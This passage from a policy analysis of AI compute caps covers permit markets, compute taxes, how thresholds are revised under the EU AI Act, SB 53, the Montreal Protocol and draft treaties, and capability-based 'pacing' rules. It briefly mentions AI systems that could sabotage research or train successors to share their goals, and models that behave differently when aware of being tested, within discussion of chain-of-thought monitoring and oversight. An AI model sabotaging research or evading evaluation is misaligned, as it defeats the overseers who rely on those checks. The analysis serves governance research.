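Permit markets also need enough traders. Christiansen and Smith note that tradable quotas may not be an option when there are too few companies for a competitive market. Only a few developers train the largest models. One of them could refuse to sell permits to a rival, or buy permits to keep others from getting them. Frequent government auctions that limit how much each company can buy would reduce the problem, but they would also make the permits more like ordinary quotas.

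### Permits meant to improve efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, have a different aim. They want to reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete, so they would regulate inference and leave training alone. They consider a cap on all AI development too harsh. Each company would get free allowances according to the formula

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

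Output is the number of FLOP the company uses, the benchmark is the power that a FLOP should take, and the assistance factor lets the government favour or penalise particular companies. A company that uses half the benchmark power per FLOP could perform twice as many FLOP with its allowance, or sell what it doesn't need. Because allowances grow with output, their total is not a fixed limit on compute.

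They model a company that gets better results from more compute but also has to pay for it. If x is the compute it uses, its utility without any permits is

u = −x^(−k) − a × x

The first term is the model's error, which shrinks as x grows, and k sets how fast. The second is the cost, at a per FLOP. The company does best at x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1)). If it can also buy or sell permits at a price b, every FLOP it uses has an extra cost of b, because it could have sold the permit instead. The best amount becomes

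x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The company always uses less when b is above zero. For example, with k = 1 and a = 0.01, it uses 10 units without permits. With b = 0.01 it uses about 7.1, or 29 percent less. Its allowance doesn't affect how much it uses, only whether it gains or loses money. With an allowance of 10 units, it sells 2.9 and is better off than without the system, while with an allowance of 5 it has to buy 2.1 and is worse off.

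The proof assumes a positive permit price, but in a real market the price depends on the cap. If every company were like this one and had an allowance of 10 units, all of them would want to sell permits, so the price would fall to zero and each would go on using 10 units. To get a price of 0.01, the government would have to limit permits to about 7.1 units per company. So the model shows that companies respond to a price on compute, which a tax could also impose, but not that a permit system will reduce compute use wherever the cap is set.

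Bornstein and Bedi point to DeepSeek as evidence that scarce computing power encourages better methods. That is a benefit for their purposes, but it would be a problem for a regulator using a cap to limit capability, because the cap would lose its effect faster.

### Taxes on useful work

ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that a compute tax would raise costs for drug developers, weather forecasters and banks detecting fraud, and that small firms could least afford it. The think tank cites an official projection that American productivity will grow by only 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, and expects AI to be important in raising that rate. It also thinks mass unemployment is very unlikely, and says labour's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined.

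These are good arguments against a general tax on AI compute. They are weaker against a tax on research at the largest developers, because a hospital or bank running an existing model would not pay it directly. Hospitals and banks would still lose something if the tax delayed better models. The points about unemployment and tax revenue are irrelevant to catastrophic risk.

FLOP are a poor tax base even when the tax is meant to address unemployment. *Position* (2026) compares a tax on compute with a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. If a company halves the compute it needs to produce 1,000 tokens, its compute tax on them also halves, although they replace as much human work as before. Calero would instead tax AI use at rates that rise with the system's capability, but only if the more capable systems turned out to be the ones replacing workers. He admits that capability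 is hard to measure and that companies could avoid a high rate by running freely available models themselves.

Taxes have practical advantages over new kinds of regulation. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that governments already know how to collect and audit them, and that the revenue could pay for oversight of AI. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax through its budget procedure with a simple majority, while most other laws may need 60 of 100 Senate votes. But officials would still have to decide which computing counts as AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity that runs a search engine would count, since the search results may later become training data.

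ITIF's strongest objection is that a national tax would send investment abroad. It says AI companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico for data centres because of opposition in parts of the United States. A national cap has the same weakness, as Singapore found when data centres moved to Johor. According to the abstract of *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019), each country can still use the 1974 rule to choose between a price and a fixed amount when several countries react to one another, provided that their uncertainties are independent. That condition probably fails for AI, since a better training method in one country soon changes the costs and dangers in the others. The rule also assumes that a country has already decided to regulate, so it cannot be used to decide whether a country should regulate alone.

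## Who may change a cap, and by what procedure

Better methods, shocks and new evidence can all make a fixed cap or tax wrong, so lawmakers have to decide who may correct it and how hard that should be. A limit restrains developers only while the government keeps it. Loosening it can bring new products and tax revenue within months, while the extra danger may take years to appear and become a later government's problem. Some people therefore want a limit that nobody can change, though such a limit could not be corrected if it proved wrong.

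### Why a government might tie its own hands

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, showed that a government that does what is best at each moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. In one example, a government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. But once there are enough houses on the plain, building the dams becomes the better choice. People foresee this and build the houses. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

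A compute cap could fail in the same way. Developers who expect the government to raise the cap will keep buying chips, and a large stock of underused chips then becomes a reason to raise it. If officials had no power to raise the cap, developers would have less reason to buy more chips than it lets them use.

The flood-plain example leaves out the possibility that the government learns something new. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied a person who is tempted to spend too early but will later find out how much they need the money. Nobody else can check that need, so a rule can't depend on it. If the likelihoods of different levels of need meet a certain condition, the best rule is a minimum amount of saving, which lets the person spend freely up to a fixed limit.

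Call the need θ, and let β be the weight the tempted person gives to the future, compared with the weight they would have chosen in advance. With no temptation, β is 1. The bound is the amount that a tempted person with need θ* would choose, where

average need in all cases above θ* = θ* / β

Applied to compute, the rule would let officials move a cap freely below a ceiling they could not raise. θ would be how badly the country needs more compute at the time, and β would be how much officials care about later danger relative to what lawmakers intended. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, then θ* = 1.5β / (2 − β).

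| Weight on later danger (β) | Need at which the ceiling starts to bind (θ*) | Share of cases in which it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |

If β is 0.5, officials are so short-sighted that a fixed cap with no discretion is best, but if β is 0.9, they should usually decide for themselves. Nobody has measured β for the politicians who would control a compute cap, so the model can show what form a good rule takes but not how high the ceiling should be. It also assumes that outsiders can never check whether the need is real. Where they can, a law could do better by specifying the evidence that would justify a change.

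The model assumes that the government always obeys the rule. Marina Halac and Pierre Yared dropped that assumption in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (2022), where a government can overspend and accept a penalty that also hurts the public. Under a similar condition, the best rule is still a single limit, with the largest available penalty for any breach. If penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare, a limit that the government will occasionally break is better than one loose enough that it never will.

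Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a great power that broke an AI treaty would suffer little beyond damage to its reputation. Reputation matters less to a country that no longer expects to gain much from trade with other countries, which could happen if advanced AI made it far richer.

A company's promise is weaker still, because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections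 would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

This looks like time inconsistency, since the pledge was easy to keep in 2023 and much harder in 2026. But the company had also seen its rivals continue without equivalent promises, which is a reason to reconsider even without temptation. Outsiders can't easily tell the two explanations apart, which is when Amador, Werning and Angeletos would limit discretion. A law covering every developer in a country would stop a company from using domestic rivals as an excuse, but not foreign ones.

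### Schedules and formulas

With a preset schedule, lawmakers set all the changes in advance, using the forecasts they have. Each change happens on its date without further decision, and anyone who wants to stop it has to get the law changed. A schedule is therefore the strongest form of commitment after a fixed number. It suits a cap that has to fall as methods improve, but only if the forecast is good. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 2× to 50×, so a schedule based on any one of them could soon be far off. In Los Angeles, the scheduled cuts came in the same year that power companies needed more permits.

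A formula sets the limit from measured data instead of a forecast, as in the EU's reserve of carbon allowances. Officials only collect the data, and the limit can move up or down as soon as they publish it. Heim and Koessler describe a compute threshold tied to whichever model has the most training compute at any given time, or set at a tenth of that model's total. Based on the public estimate for Grok 4, the one-tenth threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

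A formula based on the largest training run so far works for reporting duties but not for a hard cap. If the law forbids any run larger than the current largest, nobody can do the run that would raise the limit, so the cap stays fixed. A cap set at a tenth of the largest run would also stay fixed, and it would ban most of what leading developers do. A formula for a cap therefore needs to depend on something the cap doesn't limit, such as the measured capability of models, which the next section covers. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override any formula, because a formula can't reflect a better understanding of which models are risky.

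### Expert panels

Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a simpler method for their "Pause Button". A panel of experts would meet regularly to revise the limit, and regulators would have the power to act quickly on its advice. The panel would look for models that match an earlier model's performance with less compute. The proposal also leaves a substantial safety margin because tests of capability are imprecise.

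A panel can raise or lower a limit in response to developments that no formula anticipated. Its speed depends on how often it meets and whether its decisions are binding. Much also depends on who appoints the members, because both supporters and opponents of a limit would have reasons to pressure them. Finke expects developers to put substantial effort into satisfying any condition for loosening a limit, whatever its purpose, and warns that others might spend money to keep a limit in place after AI development had become safe.

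Governments may not accept the panel's judgment either. Suppose a treaty asked experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without a cap. A government that cared more about unemployment than the experts do, or was more willing to take risks, would see the experts' decision as a loss of sovereignty. Finke suggests giving the experts narrower tasks, such as judging whether researchers have solved a list of stated problems.

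In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff found that a government tempted to allow inflation does better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The banker should not care only about inflation, however, because he would then ignore real shocks. By the same reasoning, the people who control a compute cap should be somewhat more worried about AI than the government that appoints them, but still willing to loosen the cap in an emergency.

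### Legal thresholds and the power to amend them

The EU's AI Act has the best-known compute threshold in force. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a legal measure that the Commission issues on its own under a power the European Parliament and the member governments gave it in the original law. Either of them can block the act within three months, a period they can extend by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect about three to six months after the Commission decides on it, whereas a new law can take years.

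The Act cites technological developments, "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", as grounds for changing the threshold, and says it should "reflect the state of the art". It doesn't specify whether that means raising or lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler take it to mean that the threshold should follow the most advanced models, so it would rise as developers used more compute. But if the aim is to catch models of a given ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

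The two readings soon lead to very different numbers. Suppose a regulator set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and updated it after three years. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, a threshold that followed them would rise to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A threshold that held capability constant would fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP if methods became three times as efficient each year, which is less than 1/3,000 of the first figure.

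Heim and Koessler also think the Act's mention of hardware may be a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more dangerous, although they let more developers train one. A better understanding of which models are risky, or a change in how well society can cope with them, would also be a reason to move the threshold, but the Act mentions neither.

So far the Commission has been slow to use its power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, which dated from 2023, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Bertuzzi presents the issue as a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules.

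The Commission can leave the threshold unchanged for a while because it can also decide case by case. It can apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold if the model is as capable as those above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the duties shouldn't apply to it. A hard cap with similar exceptions would be much more open to pressure, since each exception would allow a training run that the law otherwise forbids.

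Meanwhile, EU lawmakers changed other parts of the Act through ordinary legislation. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed many duties for high-risk systems, became law on 8 July 2026. Governments and companies wanted this relief, and the full legislative process took less than eight months. The faster procedure for changing the threshold had produced nothing in the 20 months before Bertuzzi's report.

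California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives officials less power, because only the legislature can change its compute threshold. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update these definitions. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training that a model would be covered and whether outsiders could verify it. The EU's law doesn't require a regular review of its threshold.

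In October 2023, an executive order by President Biden set a US federal threshold of 10^26 operations. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the threshold regularly, and Heim and Koessler thought officials should check it at least every couple of months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had changed the threshold.

No government appears to have changed a legal threshold for training compute through the procedure written for that purpose. American officials have revised their limits on chip exports several times, but they were trying to hold back a foreign rival and did not need anyone else's agreement. The EU and California use their thresholds only to impose duties, so an outdated threshold does limited damage, while failing to update a hard cap would be more serious.

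### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the best record of any treaty in revising its limits. It first required industrial countries to cut their production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by half before the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end both by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They made further adjustments in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2007.

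They could do this because the treaty separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists assess the evidence at least every four years. A party that wants an adjustment must have its proposal circulated six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. Six months after formal notification, the new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, without ratification by their parliaments.

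Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed to an amendment phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that had replaced CFCs. It took effect in 2019, but the United States didn't ratify it until 2022.

An AI treaty that copied this procedure could lower its limit on training FLOP by a vote, but it would need a new round of ratification to cover inference or distillation if the original text had left them out. Chip companies got around the American export limits by changing quantities that the rules did not mention. Drafters would therefore have good reason to list every kind of computing at the start, even if they gave some a very high limit.

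The timing is also a weakness. The two six-month periods put at least a year between a proposal and its effect. If methods kept improving at 3× a year, a compute cap would loosen threefold in that time. Finke points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI is developing fast and exponentially. Chemical companies were also finding substitutes for CFCs, which made tighter limits cheaper to accept, but nobody has an equally profitable substitute for large training runs.

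### How two draft treaties revise their limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the level of the ban. It calls this level an imperfect proxy and recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, so Miotti expects the level to fall. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, would also have signatories discuss the level every year. Miotti's draft doesn't state how many parties must agree to a change. If they need consensus, one government could keep the old level in place while better methods made it less restrictive.

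The parties would also negotiate to create an international agency, which would take over adjusting the limits. The agency could lift the ban if there were "compelling evidence" that developers could build and control human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It would also research highly powerful AI systems, which would give it expertise but create a conflict of interest, because it would be judging the safety of its own field of work. Having a separate body review the evidence would reduce this conflict.

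Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a more detailed procedure that gives most of the power to the United States and China. The two countries are the initial members of an Executive Council, which oversees a technical body headed by a Director-General. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of the chip clusters that governments must monitor, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, and each council member has a veto.

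The technical body gets its evidence by testing models that developers have trained within the limits. These tests show how much capability a given number of FLOP now produces, so the body can detect whether methods have improved despite the ban on research. It would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models perform much better.

The need for consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it, as Scher and colleagues say, but it also lets either government stop a tightening from lasting. Suppose researchers in China found a method that made training ten times more efficient. The Director-General could cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that day, but the old limit would return after a month if either government refused to confirm the cut. The draft doesn't say whether the Director-General could then make the same cut again.

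Larger amendments also need only the council's consensus. Other countries can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. The main advantage is speed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives many more countries a say, has review conferences every five years, and its parties have never amended it. But a country that can't vote on a limit has less reason to feel bound by it. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, even small countries count towards the majority.

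| | Montreal Protocol | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the number | All parties, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | Parties at first, later an agency | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| Regular review | Scientific assessment at least every four years | At least yearly | Continuous tests; conference every three years |
| Fastest change | About a year | Not stated | Immediate, for 30 days |
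| Notice to withdraw | One year, after four years as a party | 6 months | 12 months, with removal or disabling of large chip clusters |

### Escape clauses for emergencies

An escape clause suspends or loosens a limit when stated conditions are met. The naval treaty of 1936 had one, which raised the limit on guns when Japan refused to sign. Under a compute cap, a government would most likely use an escape clause in an emergency, when it needs much more AI than the cap allows, for example to defend computer networks or design a vaccine.

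The Montreal Protocol handles exceptional needs by exempting a set quantity for a set purpose. Even after the ban on CFCs, the parties let companies make limited amounts for asthma inhalers until alternatives were ready. A country had to apply for the exemption and state how much it needed, and the exemption did not change the general limit.

Suspending the whole rule is riskier. In March 2020, the European Union suspended its limits on government deficits because of the pandemic. It kept them suspended until the end of 2023, after war and high energy prices had given governments new reasons to spend. An escape clause should therefore state when it ends as well as when it begins, and extending it should require a new decision.

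In an emergency, a government could let a named AI laboratory use a stated amount of compute above the cap for 90 days, with inspectors on site. One official body might declare the emergency, and another that isn't responsible for managing it could decide whether to extend the exemption. An epidemic or an attack on a power grid is a better trigger than a secret intelligence report because everyone can see it.

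A model trained under an emergency exemption would still exist after the emergency ended, whereas extra inference would stop. Its developer could keep running it for years, or thieves could copy it. The exemption clause would have to require the developer to delete the model afterwards or keep it in a monitored facility, which would be hard to insist on if the model had just proved very useful. It would be safer to let a government exceed limits on inference first and to allow larger training runs only if existing models were clearly not good enough.

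### Expiry dates and ways out

A cap with an expiry date ends unless governments agree to renew it, whereas a permanent cap stays until someone changes it. Lawmakers choose the date before they know what the evidence will be, and the cap can loosen automatically but not tighten. An expiry date also makes a cap easier to accept, because a government that doubts the danger knows it won't be bound forever.

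Finke looked at how eight international agreements end, including nuclear arms treaties, the Washington naval treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies a condition that would show its purpose had been achieved. Their exit rules mostly cover governments that want to leave early.

Many arms treaties let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the country itself decides whether they have. The United States used this clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used it to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still don't accept that its withdrawal was legal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a fixed term. The two countries extended it by five years in 2021, days before it would have ended, but Russia later suspended its participation, and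 the treaty has since expired.

Finke then graded seven kinds of condition for relaxing a cap on training compute by their accuracy, verifiability, effect on sovereignty and precedent. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has really fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell when it is met. It preserves sovereignty if governments stay free to act on their own judgment, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

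| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
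| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's judgments alone, and some are generous. He gives a lack of incidents a high grade for verifiability, but notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused a given harm. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. Most importantly, a quiet period under the cap is weak evidence of what stronger models would do without it.

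Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to withstand harm, is the most accurate basis for changing a cap but is hard to turn into a test. Finke gives the example of a defence against misuse that paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to break. No tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases, but when the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that made the first result its condition for loosening the cap would have loosened it too early.

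Because nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the cap, Finke would leave that task to a new organisation. The cap would apply for five years, during which governments would set up the organisation and it would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The plan follows the ozone treaties, in which governments first committed to research and agreed on limits two years later, but it starts with the limits.

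The weak point is that a government wanting to resume large training runs could reject every condition proposed in the talks, refuse an extension, and wait for the cap to end. Finke suggests that the next phase could begin even if only some of the signatories agreed, which would limit such a veto. Alternatively, the cap could stay in force until a majority voted to end it, though fewer governments might sign on those terms.

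Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He has in mind a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would have time to respond before losing their lead. He would leave the clause out if no such outsider existed.

Scher and colleagues want a year's notice for nearly the opposite reason. They use the time to make sure the departing country can't train dangerous models afterwards, and require it to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A country that leaves because it feels threatened seems unlikely to do this willingly. In case it refuses, the draft allows the remaining members to act against it, with force as a last resort. The strict exit rule therefore depends on the other members being ready to carry out threats against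 a nuclear power.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

Several of these procedures could make a cap easier to lower than to raise. A single official might be able to lower it at once, while raising it would take a long review and a large majority. The main reason is that a cap set too low only delays a larger run, while one set too high may let developers train a dangerous model before it is corrected. Making caps slow to raise would also offset a political pattern seen in emissions markets and naval treaties, where governments loosened overly tight limits within about a year but left overly loose ones alone for six years or more.

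The objection is that such a rule makes overcautious mistakes last longer. Suppose officials wrongly tighten a well-chosen cap after every ten good years. The cap is too tight about 5 percent of the time if they take six months to undo each mistake, and about 23 percent of the time if they take three years. During those periods, patients or companies go without whatever larger models would have provided. Scher and colleagues also warn that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for almost no benefit.

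Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm raising the cap too soon would do. Suppose that one proposal in ten to raise a cap would lead to a catastrophe, and that two more years of testing would prevent half of these. On average, the delay forgoes 1.8 years of benefits, because nine proposals in ten are safe, and it prevents a catastrophe in one case out of twenty. The delay is therefore worthwhile if a catastrophe would do more harm than losing 36 years of those benefits. Someone who fears human extinction will readily conclude that it would, while someone who expects a serious but recoverable accident may not.

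If either the United States or China could lower the cap alone but both had to agree to raise it again, the country that was behind would be tempted to lower it whenever its rival was about to pull ahead. MIRI's 30-day limit on emergency changes prevents this, but it also lets either country cancel a justified cut.

How long an overly strict cap holds developers back also depends on what else the law restricts. If the law caps only compute, developers can gradually make up for the cut with more efficient methods. If efficiency triples each year, they recover from a mistaken tenfold reduction in about two years, even if officials never correct it. The MIRI agreement also restricts research into new methods, so the same mistake would last until both governments agreed to reverse it.

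## Limits that move with measured capability or safety

A FLOP limit needs regular correction because compute is only a proxy for capability and risk. In 2026, several researchers and company leaders proposed measuring capability or safety and adjusting the limit based on the results. Some would keep the limit on compute, while others would limit something else.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" the automation of AI research. Pacing means controlling how soon AI systems above a given capability appear. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the letter later had more than 1,300 signatures. They think the government should start preparing to slow AI down, using measures it would not regret if the danger turned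 out to be exaggerated.

### Four options from August 2026

A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project published four options for the United States. Its researchers had spent less than a week on them and called them tentative. The researchers would start with the simplest option and move to harder ones as the government gained experience, but would use either compute shares or a delay on new models, not both.

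The simplest limit is a temporary ban on companies improving their leading models, including models they use only internally. The government could enforce the ban by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The researchers see it as a stopgap until there are rules that let training resume.

Under the compute shares, a company would have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. It would have to publish all the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions, so inspectors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used this share for capability research would be giving its discoveries to its rivals. But some safety research also improves capabilities, and publication would spread those gains to every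 competitor that is behind.

Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. This delay would slow the feedback between better models and faster research. It would also postpone when an AI system is capable enough to sabotage research or to train its successor to share its goals.

The last option is a maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors. The researchers give the example of a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. They think a good version would be the best option because it rewards whatever makes AI safer. Companies might agree to use training methods that were ten times less efficient but safer, and could advance faster when they had strong evidence of safety.

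The example figure of 1 percent a month is high, however. A company that stayed at that level would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and a 45 percent chance within five years. Risk estimates are also subjective, and the researchers concede that this option is the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

### When total compute doubles

Reserving a minimum share of compute for customers and safety research limits the share left for everything else, but the amount of compute allowed under that limit grows with the company. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, counting both R&D and inference.

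| Total compute in a year (FLOP) | Customers, at least 70% | Published safety research, at least 25% | Capability research, at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 7 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 4 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^28 | 10^28 | 2 × 10^27 |

When total compute doubles, the compute for capability research doubles too. To keep it at 10^27 FLOP, the government would have to lower the share to 2.5 percent. If methods also became three times as efficient over the same period, it would have to lower the share to about 0.8 percent to hold effective compute constant.

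The rule would still cut capability research sharply at first. If a company had been using half its compute for that research, a 5 percent share would reduce it to a tenth. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. At that rate, capability research would return to its old level after about 20 months, though it would still be a tenth of what it would have been without the rule.

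Limits set as a share of a company's compute handle some shocks better than fixed caps do. If a company loses half its chips, its research allowance also halves, so the limit still constrains it. In an emergency, the company can add as many chips for customers as it can get, although a quarter of its total compute must still go to safety research. But a tenfold gain in efficiency loosens a share limit as much as it loosens a fixed cap.

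The capability index is meant to correct for this. The government would measure the best models, for example with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the score rose too fast, the government would raise the minimum shares. Officials would not need to know whether methods were improving 2-fold or 50-fold a year, because they would respond to the combined result of methods and compute. The correction would come late, though, since the score rises only after a better model has been built and tested.

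The rule also gives companies a reason to buy more chips. For each extra chip it wanted to use for capability research, a company would have to own 20, with at least 14 of them serving customers. This would be very expensive unless customers paid well for the use of the other chips. The companies with the most customers could therefore do the most research.

### Checking how companies use their compute

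A limit on shares works only if someone can tell compute used for research from compute used for customer service. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) designed a system of records and audits to distinguish them. Both had worked on the August options.

The company would first log everything its chips do. Each entry includes the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research also include links to the code, the data and any other jobs that the work started. Entries for customer service include the model, the number of tokens and whether the results are later used in training. The log includes the text of conversations unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it.

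The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the work using both AI and human judgment. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also helps safety. This includes experimenting with methods and data, training stronger models, and using existing models to help with either. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define the boundary precisely. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle.

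Next, it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example of an unrestricted company, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research and another 2 percent to customer work that the company later trains on. In their example of a restricted company, 20 percent goes to capabilities and 51 percent to customers. The drop from 66 to 20 percent is a cut of about 3.3-fold, much milder than the cut in the August figures.

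Each report would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as having no effect on capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 5 percent of the compute in that category really went to capability work, a sample of 30 would have a 79 percent chance of including some of it. If the figure were 1 percent, the chance would be only 26 percent for one report, but a year of reports would almost certainly include some. Somebody would still have to recognise the capability work from its description.

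Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen consider the basic system too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about work done on computers outside the reported total and about capability work labeled as something else. Either could happen without the company's leaders lying outright or even knowing about it. Dean and Larsen argue that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent.

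How much that error matters depends on the size of the limit. If the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities might be using 26 percent. A company that reported 5 percent might be using 11 percent, more than twice what the August example would allow. The 6 percent is also an estimate for a proposed system, and only audits at real companies could confirm it.

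Auditors also need access that the company can't withdraw. A reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that METR, the only group with employee-like access to a leading company, was at Anthropic by invitation. A company could cooperate until an audit threatened its next training run. Another reader replied that bank examiners have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced, so a law could give AI auditors the same right.

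### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that depends much less on how a company classifies its work. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict data. He wants companies to compare how well their models predict data and to base shared safety standards partly on the results.

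A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next in a test text, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. The test text has to be held out, meaning the developer didn't train the model on it.

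The table uses OpenAI's figures, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The middle column, calculated from the first, is the probability that a predictor with the same score would assign to each correct token if that probability were constant.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
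|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: benefit from reasoning in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solve mathematical problems that had long been open |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects further major advances |

So small improvements in prediction came with very large changes in ability. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have said beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones to appear.

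He proposes that developers agree on a limit and stay within it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for passing the limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition. He expects current methods of checking model safety to work less well as models become more aware of being tested. He also thinks AI research could bring rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

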